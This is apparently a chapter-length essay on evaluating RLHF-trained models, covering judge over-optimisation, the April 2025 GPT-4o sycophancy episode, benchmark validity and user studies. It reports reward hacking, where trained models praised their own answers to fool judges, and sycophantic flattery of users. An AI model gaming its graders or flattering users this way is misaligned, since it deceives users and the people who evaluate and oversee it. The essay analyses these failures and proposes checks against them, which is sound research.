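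Both judges also tended to accept the claims in an answer about the task and about the answer's own quality. A judge has to read the answer to grade it, and any language model used as a judge could have this weakness, so one from another company might have failed too.

It also seems to have mattered that the training judge imitated the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the gold judge's scores for the models trained with those judges rose and then fell, as usual. A model that learns to exploit a close copy of a judge apparently also learns to exploit the original.

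Ordinary measures of agreement did not predict these failures. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, given written criteria for each prompt, had an agreement of 0.897 with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.893 for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The gold score collapsed after training with the non-reasoning judge, while training with the reasoning judge led to bad answers that received high gold scores. Agreement had been measured on answers that other models wrote before the training began, few of which resembled what the trained models later wrote.

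A person reading the answers would have noticed the problem almost at once. In the paper's main example, the user asks for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The reply contains no essay, and much of it is praise for how it handles the request. This failure is easier to spot than those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where RLHF produced convincing arguments for wrong answers.

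The result has limits. The models trained from the two Qwen starting points did less well on Arena-Hard. The runs were also long, and a developer who stops early may never reach such behaviour. Amazon's developers released their model from step 29 of the RLHF stage, though steps in the two recipes differ in size. But Liu and colleagues weren't trying to produce an exploit, and had added rules against it to the judge's instructions after seeing similar behaviour in early experiments.

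### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation can also affect released products and involve human judges. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Lambert quotes an example in which it replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce this behaviour and began restoring the previous version the next day.

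In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which had pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains more of the mechanism. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately.

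Before release, prompt-based evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

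The user trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI describes such trials as relying on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was judging the model partly by the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to raise. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, agreement will raise both the reward and the trial results. The trial would normally be better evidence than a benchmark because it used real users and their own prompts.

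Neither account includes figures or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the claim about the role of the thumbs ratings rests on OpenAI's own early assessment. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

### Checks for judge-pleasing

The final judge should be unrelated to the reward model and should have information the reward model lacked, such as a reference answer, search results or the output of a program. For example, a judge that can look up how often to water seedlings can mark down bad advice even when it sounds reassuring.

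Lambert describes a test in which Anthropic researchers split a set of preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one for RLHF and the other only for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. The test can show that the language model is exploiting quirks of one reward model, but not that it is exploiting tastes the labelers share, because both halves contain them.

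The developer can plot response quality against how far RLHF has moved the model from its starting point, a distance that developers who use a KL penalty already compute. To measure quality, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, has the independent judge score each one, and has people rate a small sample. If the reward keeps rising after the independent score has levelled off, the extra training is probably raising only the reward model's score. The developer should choose the stopping point using prompts that aren't in the final test.

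Distances from the starting model are comparable only within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved the model much further than picking the best of several answers, for a similar gain. Liu and colleagues showed with reasoning judges that the training judge's score and the gold score can rise together without proving that quality improved. A sudden speed-up late in training, like the one in their gold scores, is a good reason to read the answers from those steps.

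An evaluator can compare only answers of similar length, which avoids the statistical model of the judge that a length-controlled win rate relies on, but it can be hard to find enough matched pairs. Suppose the RLHF model wins 62% of 500 comparisons, but only 120 pairs differ in length by less than a tenth, and it wins 53% of those. The margin of error on the 53% is about 9 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the gain vanishes or stays intact when the answers are similar in length.

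Those 120 prompts are also unusual, because on them the SFT model wrote a lot or the RLHF model wrote little. The evaluator can reduce both problems by generating eight answers from each model for every prompt and comparing the two answers, one from each model, that are closest in length. If the RLHF model's lead disappears, length or something correlated with it explains the lead, but someone still has to decide whether the added text was useful.

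Someone who knows the subject should read a random sample of answers, without seeing the scores, and note whether each one does what the user asked. If 5% of answers have a certain fault, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 92% of the time. If a sample of 100 shows no such fault, up to about 3% of all answers could still have it. The reader should then look at the answers with the highest rewards, where exploits tend to be concentrated, and at pairs of answers on which the model judge and people disagree.

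A reader of isolated answers may miss sycophancy, because agreement looks appropriate when the user is right. The evaluator can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion and check whether the model's advice changes. For example, a gardener might say in one prompt that daily watering is obviously best and in the other that it is obviously harmful.

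## From prompt-set scores to helping people

If an RLHF model beats its SFT version on 60% of new prompts, and people who read its answers find no tricks, that still doesn't establish that the model helps people more. A prompt set compares single answers to complete requests, while people use a model through an app, add details as they remember them, and then act on the advice, which benefits a gardener, for example, only if the seedlings recover.

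Researchers have studied most of the steps between a win rate and helping people. Few of these studies isolate the effect of RLHF, because they usually compare models that also differ in many other ways.

### Agreement with other tests

A valid win rate should agree most closely with other measures of helpfulness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks in this way. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were too bunched together or too sensitive to formatting.

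Tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension ranked the models about as similarly when they measured different concepts as when they measured the same one. A developer who reports gains in both reasoning and knowledge may therefore have measured one improvement twice. Safety tests of the same concept, however, often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question gives only the fact that John and Maria often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or bad reasoning.

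Desai and colleagues also hid a fifth of the results for individual answers and tried to predict them in two ways, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores barely improved predictions for knowledge and reasoning. They helped most for refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones, where models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A combined safety score could therefore hide a loss on one of them after RLHF.

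The most important finding for win rates is that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the researchers grouped scoring formats into only two kinds, model judges and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. So AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may agree partly because both use a model judge, and a gain on both is weaker confirmation than it looks. This is an extrapolation, because the helpfulness of open-ended answers was not among the study's eleven concepts.

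*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared preference benchmarks with tests that have known answers. Across eight leading models, the correlation was 0.94 between two collections of known-answer tests, LiveBench and HELM, and 0.81 between two preference benchmarks, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. Correlations between the two groups were lower, from 0.40 to 0.68. But with only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so this comparison can't establish much by itself.

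Their experiment with damaged answers is more convincing. Changing one important fact in each of a model's answers lowered its Arena-Hard score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing them lowered it by 63%, although the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim. The researchers also asked judges to rate five qualities alongside an overall preference. Across models, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness. But unlike the experiment with damaged answers, this comparison relies on separate ratings from the same judge, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating, just as it seems to have affected Hosking and colleagues' annotators.

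Feuer and colleagues also compared three SFT versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. They combined 19 existing benchmarks that have known answers to produce the knowledge, instruction and safety scores.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
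| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in every case, almost tripling for Tulu. World knowledge fell in every case by more than the half-point margin of error. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from noise, and only Magpie became much safer.

Feuer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that judge preferences don't correlate with these concrete measures. Magpie had the largest gain on Arena-Hard and also the largest gains in safety and instruction following. DPO doesn't always reduce knowledge either, since the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 improved at factual recall after DPO. All three models in the table were trained on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which may explain their similar losses.

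### What a high ranking correlation can hide

Developers of prompt sets often defend them by pointing out that they rank models much as Chatbot Arena's voters do. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n · (n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1.

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval reached a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.98 with the voters' ranking of 38 models. Suppose those 38 had been 19 SFT models and their 19 RLHF successors, with each RLHF model just above its own SFT version in the voters' ranking. A benchmark that put the 19 pairs in the right order but reversed the two models within every pair would place each model one rank off, so Σd² would be 38 and ρ would be 1 − 228/54,834, or 0.996. This benchmark would match the voters better than AlpacaEval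 did, even though it would wrongly show RLHF making all 19 models worse.

Large differences between models mostly determine ρ, so ranking two similar models in the wrong order hardly reduces it. Features that correlate with quality across models may also be misleading within one training run. For example, better models may write longer answers on average, but a developer can make one model's answers longer without making them better.

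To validate a prompt set for measuring the effect of RLHF, researchers would need many pairs of models from before and after RLHF, and a trusted measure of how much the models in each pair differ in quality. They could then check how often the better model scores higher on the prompt set, and whether larger differences in score go with larger differences in quality.

### From the programming interface to the chat product

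Evaluators usually test a model through its API, an interface for programs. Most people use a chat product, which adds a hidden system prompt and sometimes other processing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both the API and the chat product to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each question five times, each time in a new chat with memory turned off.

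Scores across nine benchmarks averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than in chat products, with a standard error of 1.1. Every system did worse in its chat product, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the drop was about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

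The results also show how much rank correlation depends on the spread of scores. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual reliability, scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the API and product rankings had a correlation of 0.96. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. An SFT model and its RLHF successor usually have scores that are close together, as on MMLU.

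Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that each product ran exactly the same model as the matching API, so part of the gap may come from different versions. Adding system prompts that others had published for these products made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the products' answers, but didn't close the gap in accuracy. For six of the benchmarks, they used only 858 of the 28,659 questions, chosen because they reveal differences well, so the gap on the complete tests could be smaller.

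If both checkpoints lost 3.4 points, the measured effect of RLHF would stay the same. It would change if the product suited one checkpoint better, which is plausible because a developer writes the system prompt for the model it plans to release. The developer can check this by running both checkpoints in the same product, but outsiders normally can't because they don't have access to the SFT model there.

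### Over several turns

People often leave out details that they supply later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by splitting complete benchmark requests into pieces. In one request, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then adds a fact at each turn, ending with the melting. A model that answers just before the melting is mentioned will probably say three hours, then have to change its answer to five.

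GPT-4o mini played the user, and 15 models attempted six kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower than with complete requests, according to the paper's abstract. The introduction has a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a drop of 28%. Either drop is much larger than most published gains from RLHF. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts widened a lot. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep building on it after it had turned out to be wrong.

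RLHF could encourage this habit. Raters who compare single replies to a vague request may well prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, and a reward model trained on those preferences would push the language model to answer at once. This is only a hypothesis, because Laban and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints from before and after RLHF.

Newer models still do worse when requests arrive in pieces. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss depended on the task and the model, and doing well on complete requests didn't make a model more robust. They then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model's own earlier mistakes seem to matter in some conversations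 but little on average. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that access to retrieved documents doesn't remove the loss either. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both settings but still lost 5.4 points on average when requests arrived in pieces.

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from the simulated users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that these users are passive and don't correct a model's wrong assumptions, though a real person might. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues expect their figures to be underestimates, because their simulated users always supply everything the model needs eventually. Both points are reasonable, and only conversations with real people can show which matters more.

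*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions that real patients asked. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the next ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-ups may be harder to answer, so the conversation may not have caused the whole drop. But GPT-5's lead also shrank, from 17.0 points on the first question to 8.8 on the third, so testing only opening questions would have shown a lead almost twice as large as the later one.

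### When people use the model

A model's lead can shrink in the same way when a person uses the model to answer questions. For *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. In the main study, they randomly assigned 650 paid participants to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants could ask the model whatever they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Some used the model from the start, while others first tried each question alone.

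On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the model and 5 among those who tried the question first. Participants often left out part of the question, which made GPT-4o less accurate in mathematics. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o. A model's accuracy on a question had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people who used it on that question. The researchers would have expected about 0.9 if the model's accuracy had carried over fully.

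*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as possible with no model, a model that completed code, or a model that answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except that they added the GPT-4o group later. Programmers without a model took about 400 seconds per task.

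| Model | Change in time per task | Code completions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

People worked faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one, but accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it lower. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and in the chat version it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. The lower acceptance and ratings seem to reflect these problems rather than how quickly people finished. A developer who trained on accepted suggestions would have favoured the smaller model, even though it saved no time.

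Programmers generally worked faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval, the standard coding benchmark of the time, but the gains in speed weren't proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version, and programmers were 23% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but programmers were only 8% faster with it. The 95% interval for that 8% runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so the benefit could still be substantial. None of the models detectably increased the number of tasks programmers completed. Programmers handled data and edited code faster with the models, but they took 11% longer on algorithmic problems, the type that HumanEval contains.

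These models are now old, and more recent studies have given mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, though it didn't help on one long-form test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners did practical laboratory work, and access reduced the time and the number of attempts they needed for cell culture. However, those who used the models more didn't do better. The paper warns that a model's results on knowledge tests may overstate how much it helps in a laboratory.

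Doctors don't automatically benefit from a good model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

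The biology studies and the trials with doctors mainly compare working with a model to working without one. A developer who wants to know whether RLHF was worthwhile needs to compare a model trained with RLHF to one trained without it, and that difference is usually smaller and harder to detect.

### Variety and calibration

Some qualities, such as variety, can't be seen in any single answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a metaphor about time, and a model tells them all that time is a river. If judges prefer that metaphor to the alternative every time, the model has a win rate of 100% despite the lack of variety.

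This is close to what Jiang and colleagues found when they gave that request to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each. Most answers fell into two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. For each of 100 open-ended requests, they also measured how similar a model's 50 answers were to one another. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also repeated one another, and two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

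The experiment doesn't show how much of this sameness comes from RLHF. The OLMo 2 checkpoints are better evidence of this, since both SFT and DPO narrowed the range of stories those models were likely to write. Preference training on majority votes could have this effect even if every vote is sincere. If 13 of 25 people prefer one answer and 12 prefer another, the first wins the vote, and training makes the model more likely to give it to everybody. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each item and found that reward models and model judges matched people's ratings less well when tastes differed.

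Judges also can't assess calibration from a single answer. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it expresses 90% confidence. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One sounds certain every time. The other sounds certain on 60 questions, all of which it gets right, and doubtful on the other 40, half of which it gets right. The second model is more useful because its users know which answers to check. But a judge who compares one pair of answers at a time may well prefer the confident wording.

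Feedback training could damage calibration. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, cite earlier research in which tuning on human feedback tended to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs. If the model doesn't also become right more often, those probabilities will overstate how reliable its answers are. An evaluator can test both variety and calibration with an ordinary prompt set. For variety, they generate many answers to each prompt and count the different ideas. For calibration, they use questions with known answers and compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

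### The case for prompt sets

Despite the many gaps between a win rate and a benefit to users, the main argument against testing only with users is the cost of detecting a small improvement. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, people took 358 seconds per task on average, with a standard deviation of 153. If that is the spread between people, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving in time would need about 1,150 programmers in each of two groups. Gift cards alone would cost about $34,000 at the study's rate of $15 per person. About 780 prompts are enough to detect a true win rate of 55%, and the judgements would cost less than $5 at AlpacaFarm's prices. A 55% win rate and a 5% saving in time aren't equivalent, but a developer with 20 checkpoints to compare can afford only the prompt-based test.

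Prompt sets are also repeatable. Both checkpoints answer the same requests, so differences between users can't affect the comparison, and a later researcher can judge the saved answers again by a stricter standard. Researchers can't repeat a user study with the same participants under the same conditions, because the participants have already done it once.

The models with higher benchmark scores were often also more helpful to people. People did better with GPT-4o than with Llama in *ChatBench*, and programmers tended to work faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval. The scores exaggerated the benefit more than they misranked the models. This supports using prompt sets to find large improvements, but the models compared in both studies differed much more than an SFT model and its RLHF successor do.

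Testing with users doesn't always give better evidence than prompt-based benchmarks. OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had real people making their own requests, but it relied on signals such as thumbs ratings, which didn't reveal the model's flattery. Field trials also rarely isolate the effect of RLHF, because companies tend to release several changes to a model at once.

Simulated users might eventually be a compromise. Chang and colleagues trained a model to imitate their participants, which raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by 22 to 26 points on new questions. But they needed thousands of real conversations to train it, and it might not imitate gardeners or patients equally well.

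### Evidence about RLHF itself

Tuning as a whole clearly helps ordinary users, since a base model often fails to answer them at all. SFT already fixes most of that, so it is harder to tell what preference training adds. The studies of programmers, doctors and people answering test questions can't isolate its effect, because they compare different models, or people with and without a model.

In *RealHumanEval*, programmers used base models for code completion and tuned versions of the same models in a chat window. They rated the chat models as much more helpful but performed about equally well with both. Because the interface changed along with the training, the ratings may simply reflect a preference for chat.

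Wen and colleagues come closest to measuring how RLHF affects people's decisions. Their question-answering task resembles ordinary use because people relied on a model's argument to choose between two answers. When the model had been trained with RLHF, people chose the wrong answer more often and reported more confidence in their wrong answers. Despite the experiment's limits, this is direct evidence that RLHF can leave users worse off.

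Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with a version of InstructGPT. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

Writers accepted suggestions from GPT-3 71% of the time and from InstructGPT 70% of the time, even though Ouyang and colleagues' labelers had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The setting probably explains the difference. A base model is bad at answering requests but good at continuing text, and these writers had already supplied text to continue. A model that wins by a large margin on a prompt set may therefore have no advantage when people use it for something else.

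The two models affected the essays differently. The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and grouped similar points together. At one setting of the grouping, 94% of the points were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. The text the writers contributed themselves was as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from InstructGPT's suggestions. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with SFT as well as RLHF, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Its measures of variety also don't show whether the essays were good.

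A company with both checkpoints could run a much better test by randomly assigning users to the SFT or RLHF model behind the same interface and letting them bring their own problems. If about 60% of users solve their problem, detecting a difference of one percentage point would take roughly 38,000 people in each group, a tiny share of a large chatbot's traffic. The company would have to measure whether the answer helped, such as whether a student passes the next quiz or a program still works a week later, rather than whether people liked it. For the gardener, it could ask after two weeks whether the seedlings are still alive.
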